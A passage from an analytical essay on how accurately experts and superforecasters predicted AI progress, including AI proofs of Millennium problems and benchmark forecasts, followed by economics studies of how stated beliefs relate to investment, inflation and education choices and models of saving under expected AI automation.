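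These were large surprises, even though each is only one event. The published 50% date doesn't show what chance the researchers of 2023 gave to the first three years. As a rough estimate, the curve that fitted Henrik's answers in the earlier example, stretched to reach 50% after 27 years, gives those three years less than half a percent. The survey's average was probably higher, because a few early dates raise it, but it almost certainly wasn't high. The survey also counts a task as feasible up to a year before a lab finishes building the system. By that definition Navier–Stokes was feasible by September 2025 at the latest, which makes the miss slightly worse.

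### When the question resolves

LEAP's panelists forecast a slightly different event from the AI Impacts respondents. Under the resolution criteria in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the answer is "no" unless there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that a solution has been found by an AI, or by people who testify that an AI helped substantially. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

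The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution until at least two years after a suitable outlet has published it, and only if mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had printed the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI released it, the institute could not consider it until September 2028 (Infobae, *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende*, 2026). The wait for the Riemann hypothesis will be longer, because no journal had published a readable version of the proof by December (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing*, 2026).

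Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had checked these rules before he answered. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the two-year wait let him put 2027 almost at zero. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His score, like the median expert's, depends heavily on whether one grades the feat or the wording:

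| Forecast | Penalty if the answer is "yes" | Penalty if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by 2027: 2% | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Median expert, by 2030: 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030: 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The official answer for 2027 will probably be "no", which would reward both of them even though the event happened more than a year before the deadline. The answer for 2030 is also uncertain. The institute announced that the Poincaré proof had met the conditions seven years after the proof was published, and a similar delay now would last until 2033.

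The median expert's 10% for 2027 is too high for someone who took the two-year rule seriously. Many experts had probably not looked it up, or thought that an informal statement from the institute would be enough. If so, their 10% was mostly a judgment about AI, and it was too low. The looser reading isn't absurd. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", and someone at the Forecasting Research Institute will have to decide whether remarks like that are a credible report. On the prize itself, he told the BBC that the institute hadn't decided, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

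The test for substantial help could also be disputed. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician made public a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. If that draft is correct, a panel could reasonably say that the Riemann hypothesis didn't need AI, so Navier–Stokes is the safer case for meeting the test.

An even stricter third version of the question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Alpöge steered Claude toward a promising approach, so his proof probably fails the independence requirement. OpenAI's might too, because its staff moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

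### Two scored sets of forecasts

The Millennium problems make a vivid case, but someone who picks cases after the fact can make any group of forecasters look foolish. It is better to write down all the questions first and score every one that comes due. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a tournament it held in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technology. By September 2025 it could score 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

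| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were surely related. If the Olympiad result could happen only if the other three did too, the chances rise to 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. These are the highest chances their forecasts allow, and the superforecasters did badly even on that assumption.

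Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on green technology too, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The typical individual in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

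Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and followed AI closely, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
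| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

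The benchmark forecasts are good, though those for FrontierMath are less impressive than they look. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and two-thirds of the respondents answered after that, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, as the three companies had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8 times, so even tripling from the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been far too low. The respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry. Some of those with the highest forecasts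 had expected job losses to make technology a main public concern, but this hadn't happened by the end of 2025.

Survey respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for AI persuasion. This forecast cannot be checked because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of rated risks in April 2025.

### The time-horizon forecast

In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best model can complete, for the end of 2026. The question required 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

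The panel's number implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the horizon doubled at that pace until the middle of 2024 and has doubled every four months since. Those paces are for 50% success, so they are only a rough guide here. If the horizon doubles every four months, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

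The panel's longer forecast is later than either pace implies. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. From the Mythos score, doubling every four months would reach eight hours in October 2026, and doubling every seven months would do so by about the end of February 2027. The panel's dates require the trend to slow a lot and almost at once, though forecasters may have good reasons to expect some slowing.

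The latest values are imprecise because METR has run short of hard tasks. By July 2026 the best models had effectively reached the top of its scale, and Wiblin could say only that they often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

### Tasks from the AI Impacts surveys

Some of the 39 tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in 2023 are now easy to judge, and others may never be.

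| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2045 | Done |
| Win the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | By 2033 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Build a payment-processing website | By 2028 | Very probably feasible |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | By 2033 | Open |
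| Beat the best Go players after equally few games | By 2033 | Nobody can say without an experiment |

The mathematics forecasts were much too late. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, about 19 years before the forecast date for journal-worthy theorems. A lab whose system can settle the Navier–Stokes problem could presumably also build one that wins a student contest. The best evidence on the payment website forecast is that by December 2025 programmers could give Claude a single short prompt and get a whole app after it had worked unsupervised for 10 or 20 hours.

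The forecast for laundry folding is harder to judge. Companies have published videos of robots folding clothes, but a video of one robot folding familiar shirts doesn't show that it could keep up with a clothing store employee. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot that could do so in the early 2020s. Those surveyed in 2023 still placed it in the future, so the earlier group was probably too optimistic.

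The definition of "feasible" makes it easier to prove that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. A forecast was too late if a machine performed the task before the predicted date. But if the date passed and no machine had performed the task, the forecast could still have been right, because a lab might have been able to build such a machine within a year and not bothered. A review of these forecasts will therefore find more that were provably too late than provably too early.

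Revisions between survey waves are also inconclusive. Most of the task dates from 2016 had moved later by 2023, which suggests that the first respondents' dates were too early. But the organizers kept every old task in the survey, including any that machines could arguably already do. Respondents who think machines can already do a task can't answer lower than "zero years", so anyone who disagrees raises the average above zero. The average date for such a task will therefore tend to move later each time someone repeats the survey.

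Company targets raise a similar problem, and the company also judges for itself whether it met them. OpenAI had set September 2026 as its target for an "automated research intern", and on September 6 it announced that it had succeeded. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) put only a 43% chance on the announcement meeting the target's strict wording, mainly because the wording calls for an "autonomous" system. This much uncertainty about something that has already happened suggests that the target was too vague to test anyone's foresight.

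### Revisions in one direction

A forecast can look wrong before its date arrives. If a forecaster already knows that next month's news will probably push her number up, she should raise it now. Suppose she gives a milestone a 40% chance and expects news that will move her to either 60% or 20%. If the two are equally likely, her average future forecast is 40%, and she has no reason to change. If she thinks there is an 80% chance of moving to 60%, the average is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, and she should say 52% today. In general, where *p* is her forecast now and *p*′ her later one,

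*p* = E[*p*′]

where E means the average over everything she might learn. A single revision, even a large one, is compatible with this rule. A long run of revisions in the same direction is not what it predicts, just as a fair coin seldom lands heads eight times in a row.

Changes in forecast dates are a little harder to interpret than changes in probabilities, because the dates should move later while nothing happens. Ruth, from the earlier example, gave her milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. If 2030 passes without the milestone or any other news, she has to rescale the remaining 90% to 100%, which moves her median from 2040 to about 2044. This likely move to a later date is balanced by the 10% chance that the milestone would have arrived by 2030. The passage of time can't explain repeated moves to earlier dates.

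FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how well-known forecasters changed their predicted dates, using roughly the same definition for all of them. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved theirs later, as did Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster who revised their date moved it earlier.

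These forecasters read the same news, so when they move their dates together, it counts as roughly one revision. Over three years their dates moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, which looks more like overreaction than a steady bias. Some of the later dates in 2025 may be the harmless drift that Ruth's example shows. But the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising two to three times as fast in September 2024, and it kept that pace while forecasters moved their dates later and back again. Wiblin gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents were slop and would need another decade, then wrote two months later that he had never felt so far behind.

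In the FutureSearch post, the writer admitted he felt he knew which way he would revise his forecast next. By the rule above, he should already have revised it that way.

The evidence is better that forecasters consistently underestimate what AI will be able to do in the near future. The outcomes for the Olympiad, the three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, the Millennium problems and the time horizon all came sooner or were higher than most forecasters expected. The exceptions, such as SWE-bench Verified, were mostly small. Forecasters who have been surprised in the same direction this often should probably predict faster progress on checkable tasks than feels natural.

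### From benchmarks to jobs

Forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't show that someone is also right about jobs. The AI Futures Project notes that its 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks and expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected it later than 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the results don't support one group's view of 2030 over the other's.

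Epoch AI explains that some people expect human-level machines to take decades, even though they expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they think a high score is a poor sign that a machine can do a job. Lifland, who expects such machines much sooner, disagrees with the Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil mainly on this point. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was essentially unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

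METR's time horizons show why a model can score well on a benchmark and still be unable to do a job. The tasks are well-specified software work, which suits AI because a computer can check the result. METR also times people who are new to the code, and an employee who knows it well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that when a model's average success rate on a set of tasks is 50%, it completes a third of them every time, a third sometimes and a third never. An employer can have the model retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but still needs a person for those it never completes.

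Forecasts within the AI Impacts surveys differ in the same way. Researchers' forecasts for mathematics, where a computer can check every step, were decades too late. But between 2016 and 2023, they pushed back their forecast for automating truck driving by about eight years. Forecasts that AI would soon replace radiologists were also wrong.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agrees, but points to revenue as a possible counterexample, since customers started paying for AI faster than either group expected. Revenue is the best evidence here that adoption can happen faster than forecast, but it doesn't measure how many workers AI has replaced, because companies may also buy AI to help their staff.

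Driverless taxis will provide a cleaner test. The median LEAP expert expected them to make about 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2%. He argues that AI's capabilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, as companies build cars and win permission one city at a time. The 2022 tournament's next questions, including one on labor force participation in rich countries, resolve in 2030. Nobody can check until then whether the people who forecast benchmarks accurately were also accurate about work.

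## Studies that measure beliefs and choices in the same people

People are already making choices that depend on what they expect AI to do to their jobs. How well those choices reveal their beliefs depends on how closely people act on what they believe. Economists have measured how closely they do by asking people what they expect and recording what the same people do. The studies below concern stock returns, inflation and graduates' pay, not AI.

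### One choice, two unknowns

In the bargaining game that Manski analyzed, four of six kinds of player made the same offer despite having different preferences and beliefs. Economists call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data on choices would not show which beliefs and preferences produced them.

Investing gives a numerical example. In a standard model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, the share of her wealth that an investor should hold in stocks is

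*share* = (*expected return* − *safe return*) / (*risk aversion* × *variance*)

Risk aversion is a number that is higher for people who dislike risk more. Volatility measures how much returns differ from year to year, and the variance is the square of the volatility. The volatility of US stocks has been about 20%, so the variance is about 0.04.

Suppose Carla holds 60% of her wealth in stocks. If her risk aversion is 4, she must expect stocks to beat a safe investment by 0.6 × 4 × 0.04, or 9.6 percentage points a year. But experiments usually find values for risk aversion between 3 and 10, so even if we knew her portfolio exactly, her expectation could be anywhere from 7 to 24 points.

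Researchers can get around the problem by assuming what people believe, but only if they agree on what to assume. Manski describes three studies of education choices that made different assumptions, all of them reasonable. Richard Freeman assumed that students expect to earn the average income of earlier graduates in their field. Willis and Rosen assumed that students know how income actually depends on ability. Manski and David Wise assumed that students judge a college by their own test score and the average score there.

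### Investors' expectations and their portfolios

*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) matched survey answers from clients of the investment firm Vanguard with their account records. Every two months, Vanguard asked clients what return they expected from the US stock market over the next year. The paper's 2020 revision covers 46,419 responses from February 2017 to June 2020. The average respondent was 60 years old and had $520,000 at the firm. Only 2.5% to 4% of clients answered when Vanguard first contacted them, and those who did were wealthier and traded more than those who didn't.

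Among investors of similar age, wealth, sex and region, those who expected a return one percentage point higher held about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in stocks. With a risk aversion of 4 and a volatility of 20%, Merton's formula predicts a difference of 1 / (4 × 0.2²), or 6.25 points, about nine times as large.

Extreme caution could explain such a weak response, but only if the respondents had a risk aversion of 36. Under the formula, people that cautious would hold only about 4% of their wealth in stocks if they expected stocks to beat safe investments by six percentage points a year, whereas the respondents held 67.5%.

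An observer who used the formula to infer beliefs from portfolios could be wrong in either direction. If one group of investors expects a return one point higher than another group, its stock share will be about 0.7 points higher, and the observer will conclude that the two groups' expectations differ by only 0.7 / 6.25, or about 0.1 points.

Now suppose the observer uses portfolios to infer expectations. If one group holds 70% in stocks and another holds 60%, the formula implies that the first expects a return 1.6 percentage points higher. In the Vanguard data, the difference is only about 0.4 points, because stock shares and expected returns are weakly correlated, at about 0.16. An investor whose stock share is one standard deviation above average therefore expects a return only about 0.16 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation is about 26 points for the stock share and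 6 points for the expected return, so ten extra points in stocks correspond to 10/26 × 0.16 × 6 points of expected return.

| Comparison | Formula's estimate of the difference in beliefs | Difference in stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Stock shares differ by 0.7 points because beliefs differ | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| One group holds 70% in stocks, another 60% | 1.6 points | about 0.4 points |

The errors go in opposite directions because beliefs have only a small effect on portfolios, while other factors have large effects. For instance, investors over 70 held about 20 percentage points less in stocks than investors under 40. Someone who attributes a ten-point gap entirely to beliefs will overestimate how much people disagree.

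The formula errs in the opposite direction when beliefs change suddenly. After the stock market crash of March 2020, investors' average expected return fell by more than four percentage points. If they had followed the formula and thought stocks no riskier than before, they would have cut their stock share by at least 25 percentage points. They cut it only a little, so someone inferring their beliefs from their portfolios would have missed most of the fall in expected returns.

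### Why portfolios respond so weakly

Part of the explanation is that survey answers are noisy. If an investor who expects a 6% return types 10% because she is in a hurry, her portfolio will look too cautious for the belief she reported. Errors like this flatten the measured slope even when people act on their beliefs perfectly.

Giglio and colleagues corrected for some of this noise by combining two measures of each person's expectation, the return they stated and one calculated from the probabilities they gave for five ranges of returns. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.49. Combining them raised the slope from 0.7 to about 1.2, which suggests that around two-fifths of the variation in the stated returns was noise.

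Noise could explain the whole gap only if it made up almost nine-tenths of the variation in beliefs. That is hard to believe, because people tended to give similar answers from one survey to the next, and lasting differences between individuals accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation. People who spent longer on the survey also showed no stronger link between beliefs and portfolios than people who rushed.

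The rest of the gap seems to come from what happens between forming a belief and acting on it. Giglio and colleagues measured the slope separately for different accounts and investors, after correcting for noise:

| Accounts or investors | Extra percentage points in stocks per extra point of expected return |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 1.2 |
| Tax-advantaged account of the same people | 1.4 |
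| Replace less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.7 |
| Replace more than 4% a month | 1.8 |
| Log in less than once a month | 1.0 |
| Log in at least seven times a month | 1.6 |
| Not confident in their forecast | 0.8 |
| Extremely confident | 1.4 |
| Tax-advantaged, active, attentive and extremely confident | 3.6 |

The last figure equals the slope the formula predicts for a risk aversion of 7, which is well within the usual range. The figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 to 6, because few people meet all four conditions.

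Inertia is probably the most important of these causes. Investors whose expectations had changed a lot were no more likely to trade than those whose expectations had stayed the same. When investors did trade, optimists tended to buy stocks and pessimists to sell them. So a portfolio usually reflects what its owner believed when she last changed it.

Default options make this worse, because the owner may never have made a choice. Many US employers enroll new staff in a retirement plan automatically and pick the investments for them. An earlier study of Vanguard's automatically enrolled savers found that 89% still had all their money in the default investment a year later, so their portfolios are evidence of what the employer chose. But the slope in employer plans was only slightly lower than in tax-advantaged accounts that people manage themselves (1.3 against 1.4), and the difference could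 be due to chance, so defaults can't be the main reason for the weak response in this sample.

Low confidence differs from the other obstacles because it may be a sensible reason not to act on an estimate. Someone who says 8% but thinks her guess is worthless has no reason to change her savings because of it.

### A choice without the usual obstacles

An experiment can remove the influence of taxes, defaults and old decisions by giving people a new choice that depends on a single belief. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues did this with US consumers in *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (2015). In the summer of 2010, 771 people forecast inflation for the next 12 months and, more than 30 questions later, made ten choices between two investments. Five months later, 734 of them did both again.

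Investment A paid $550 if prices didn't rise, $500 if they rose by 1%, and so on down to $50. Investment B paid a fixed sum of between $100 and $550, depending on the question. After each survey, the researchers drew two participants and one question at random, and a year later paid those two according to what they had chosen.

A person who expects 5% inflation expects A to pay $300. If she cares only about the average payoff, she should choose A when B pays less than $300 and B when it pays more. Each extra percentage point of expected inflation lowers A's expected payoff by $50, so she should choose A one fewer time. In the data, people chose A only about 0.2 fewer times for each extra point they had forecast.

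That looks like another very weak response, but forecasts and choices match better when the comparison is reversed. Armantier and colleagues grouped people by how often they chose A and averaged each group's inflation forecasts. The averages were close to what the choices implied. For instance, always taking the fixed sum implied expecting at least 9% inflation, and the people who did so gave an average forecast of 9.3% in the first survey.

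We would expect this pattern if people acted on their beliefs but reported them with a lot of error. The errors make choices appear less responsive to forecasts, but they mostly cancel out when one averages the forecasts of everyone who made the same choice. The choices in this experiment were therefore a good guide to a group's average belief but a worse guide to an individual's. In the two surveys, only 32% and 41% of participants made the choice with the highest expected payoff under their own forecast.

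Attitudes to risk explain some of the rest. Participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 1 to 7, and one step up this scale changed their choices about as much as expecting two points less inflation. Someone who ignored this could easily mistake a cautious person for one who expects high inflation.

Surveying the same people twice gave a stricter test. When people's forecasts rose between surveys, they usually chose A less often, with a correlation of −0.49 between the two changes. Armantier and colleagues used people's choices in the first survey to estimate their attitudes to risk, then predicted their choices in the second survey from their new forecasts. The predictions were exactly right for 41% of people, compared with 16% if people had chosen at random. Errors were more common among people who had less education or did poorly on a short test of numeracy and financial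 knowledge.

The experiment shows that most people can act on their beliefs when the link is this clear, but not that they do so in daily life, where decisions don't come with a table of payoffs. The results also exclude roughly one in ten participants, who switched back and forth between A and B in ways that no belief could explain.

### Expected pay and college majors

Choosing what to study is a big decision that people usually make only once. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, prompted a second decision by changing students' beliefs in the middle of a survey. In 2010 they asked 488 New York University students what they would earn at age 30 with a degree in each of several fields, and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then showed the students what graduates in those fields actually earned and asked the questions again.

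On average, the students had overestimated the pay of women with economics or business degrees by 31%. They revised their expectations for their own pay, but by much less than they had misjudged other people's pay.

Before the students saw the figures, their plans seemed to follow expected pay closely. If one student expected business to pay 10% more relative to the humanities than another student did, her odds of graduating in business rather than the humanities were about 16% higher. But when a student raised her own estimate by 10% after seeing the figures, her odds rose by only about 1.5%, too small a change to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Leaving out students who changed their estimates by more than $50,000 raised the increase to about 2.7%.

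Wiswall and Zafar attribute the difference to taste. A student who loves engineering may also expect to be good at it and earn well from it. Pay looks decisive when she is compared with a classmate who hates engineering, although she might choose the subject at half the salary. Comparing her answers with those she gave a few minutes earlier, before she saw the figures, removes the effect of taste because the figures changed only what she expects to earn. In their full model, tastes accounted for most of the differences between majors, while expected pay raised the average odds of choosing economics or business over the humanities by just 4%.

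The true response may be larger than the measured one, because students had only a few minutes to reconsider their degrees and reported a probability instead of actually changing majors. The response was nearly twice as large among first- and second-year students, who can switch more easily. Still, the true response would have to be many times the measured one to match the difference found by comparing students.

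Tastes that are correlated with beliefs make choices look more sensitive to beliefs than they are. This is the opposite of the error in the first comparison of investors, where inertia makes choices look less sensitive than they would be if people reconsidered their choices.

### Trusting the answer or the choice

The usual argument for trusting choices over survey answers is that people can lose money by choosing badly but not by answering carelessly. The inflation experiment supports this to some extent, since its choices seem to have contained less error than its forecasts. A skeptic could go further and argue that the weak link between investors' answers and their portfolios shows that the answers aren't the beliefs people act on.

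The answers aren't meaningless, though, because they predict which way people trade. The link is also stronger among people who pay attention, trade often and trust their own forecasts, as we'd expect if people act on their beliefs. Attentive investors may also answer surveys more carefully, and the correction for noise may not remove all of that difference, but this would still mean that careful answers contain real information.

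High stakes also do little to make a choice good evidence of belief if the person gave it little or no thought. A retirement account can hold half a million dollars in investments that its owner picked in five minutes in 2009. In such cases, a survey answer is probably better evidence of what the person believes now, even if it is noisy. A choice deserves more weight when it is recent and deliberate, and when few motives other than the belief could explain it.

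Asking people is usually the right way to find out what they expect, but their answers don't reliably show what they will do. In all three studies, choices varied with stated beliefs much less than a simple model or comparison would suggest.

### What a study of automation beliefs would need

Automation is harder to study this way than stock returns, because expecting it can be a reason to save more or to save less. Researchers would therefore have to ask a worker how likely she thinks automation is, and also what she expects her income and the return on her savings to be if it happens and if it doesn't.

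Studies that measure both beliefs and choices should use both of the AI Impacts wordings, fixed years and fixed probabilities, because researchers can estimate the noise by comparing two noisy measures, as they did in the Vanguard survey. Some of the gap between the answers would come from the framing effect, so the order and wording should be randomized. Questions about risk tolerance, patience and how much people like their work would help to separate preferences from beliefs. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may both expect rapid automation and want a job in the industry, just as the student who loves engineering expects it to pay well.

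Records of saving, job changes and course enrollment would be better than people's own accounts of them. Researchers should also record when each person last made an active decision, and try to reach people when they have to make one, such as when they start a job or choose a degree. The Vanguard data suggest that beliefs and choices are much more closely linked among people who have made an active decision. For each one-point change in expected return between surveys, investors' trading changed their stock share by 0.2 points on average. The change was 0.6 points among those who had traded, and 0.9 among those who had traded after bringing in a large amount of new money.

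Following the same people for several years would let researchers control for tastes that stay the same, but it wouldn't show whether beliefs about AI cause people's choices. Someone might become more worried about AI because her employer is failing, and start saving for the same reason. Giving a random half of the participants accurate information about AI, as Wiswall and Zafar gave students information about pay, would help separate the effect of beliefs from other causes. Researchers would then need to check over time whether participants change what they do, as well as what they say they will do.

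The study would need roughly 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 between automation beliefs and saving, which is about a third of the correlation between investors' beliefs and their portfolios. Splitting the sample by age or occupation would require several times as many people.

Researchers who can't collect all their data from the same people may still be able to combine sources. Meango, Henry and Mourifie (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, propose using people's stated choices in hypothetical scenarios to estimate hidden differences between them, then correcting for those differences when analyzing real choices. If the hypothetical and real choices come from different people, the method gives a range for the effect instead of a single estimate.

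## Saving, retirement accounts and share sales

A worker who expects AI to take her job may respond by saving either more or less, depending on what she thinks her savings will be worth afterward and whether she expects to have any other income.

### Greta and Felix

Greta earns 100 now and will live on her savings in retirement. Suppose that her savings earn no interest, that she cares equally about both periods, and that her satisfaction from spending an amount is its natural logarithm, so each doubling of her spending adds the same satisfaction. If she saves *s*, she wants the highest value of

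ln(100 − *s*) + ln(*s*)

Saving one more unit lowers her satisfaction now by 1/(100 − *s*) and raises it later by 1/*s*. These amounts are equal when *s* is 50, so she saves half.

Now suppose Greta thinks there is an even chance that AI will make her savings useless, because everyone is dead, or unneeded, because everyone is rich. Saving then helps her in only half of the futures she considers possible, and the best amount satisfies

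1/(100 − *s*) = 0.5/*s*

This gives *s* = 33, so her belief in early automation lowers her saving by a third.

Felix also earns 100 now, but he expects to earn another 100 later. He can spend the same in both periods without saving anything, so he saves nothing. If he comes to think there is an even chance that AI will end his later wage while his savings keep their value, he wants the highest value of

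ln(100 − *s*) + 0.5 ln(100 + *s*) + 0.5 ln(*s*)

The best amount satisfies 1/(100 − *s*) = 0.5/(100 + *s*) + 0.5/*s*, which simplifies to 4*s*² + 100*s* − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is *s* ≈ 39.

| Chance of the AI scenario | Greta saves | Felix saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 47 | 20 |
| 33% | 40 | 33 |
| 50% | 33 | 39 |
| 90% | 9 | 48 |

An observer who sees someone save 33 can't tell whether she is in Greta's position and thinks the chance is 50%, or in Felix's and thinks it is 33%. Most workers are in both positions, since they will need a pension and might lose their wages before they retire.

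A small chance of AI changes Felix's saving far more than Greta's. This is partly because he would have nothing to live on without his wage, and under logarithmic satisfaction, spending nothing is infinitely bad. If he could count on benefits of 30 after losing his job, he would save 8 instead of 20 at a 10% chance of AI, and 24 instead of 39 at a 50% chance. So his saving also depends on how generous he expects government benefits to be.

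### Saving to own AI labor

In Felix's case, he loses his wage to AI and no one else receives it. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, instead assumes that the wage goes to whoever controls the AI that does the job, and that richer households will control more of that AI. This gives people a reason to save before the AI arrives.

The model concerns transformative AI, which here means AI that both speeds up economic growth and replaces human workers. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all labor. The total amount of labor stays the same, and each household receives a share of it that depends on its wealth at that moment. If every other household owns the average amount of capital *K*, a household that owns *k* receives

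(*k*/*K*)^*λ*

times the average share. With *λ* = 0, everyone gets an equal share, as if the government gave each worker an AI replacement and let them keep its pay. With *λ* = 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labor, and with *λ* = 2 it gets 21% more.

All households in the model are identical and hold the same beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Maresca tried two sets of beliefs, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus forecasts, which put more probability on the next few years. The model predicts these interest rates in the first year:

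| How households share AI labor | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (*λ* = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to wealth (*λ* = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Mostly to the richest (*λ* = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

With *λ* = 1, households initially save about 80% of the economy's output. With *λ* = 0, they expect to be much richer soon and have no need to compete, so for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces and run down its capital. Beliefs about when AI will arrive are the same in both versions, so inferring them from saving also requires knowing how people expect society to divide the gains.

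Interest rates rise in the model even though people save a lot, which usually lowers rates. Only capital gives its owner a claim on AI labor, so people will lend money only at a rate that makes up for the gain they would miss by not owning more capital. Suppose each household owns 100 units of capital, and its share of all future AI wages would be worth 500 today. With *λ* = 1, one more unit of capital would raise that share by 1%, which is worth 5. If there is a 2% chance that the AI arrives next year, the extra unit brings an expected gain of 0.1, or 10 percentage points on top of its ordinary return.

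No household gets ahead of the others, because they all save equally hard. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because every household would be better off if they could all agree to save less.

The model shows that the incentive to save could be large, but it is a poor guide to how much people will save. Maresca calls the 80% saving rate extreme and expects real households to respond less. Those households probably also have different beliefs from Cotra or the Metaculus forecasters, who follow AI closely. I expect the fixed supply of AI labor to be the assumption that matters most to critics of the prisoner's dilemma, because in reality savings can pay for data centers, which create more AI labor for everyone to share. Maresca leaves that possibility to later research.

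The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* reaches a similar view without a model. It argues that machines able to do all the work would make factories and data centers more important relative to people, and it disputes the common claim that money would then stop mattering. Someone who accepts this has a reason to save, and to own shares rather than cash.

### People who skip their pensions

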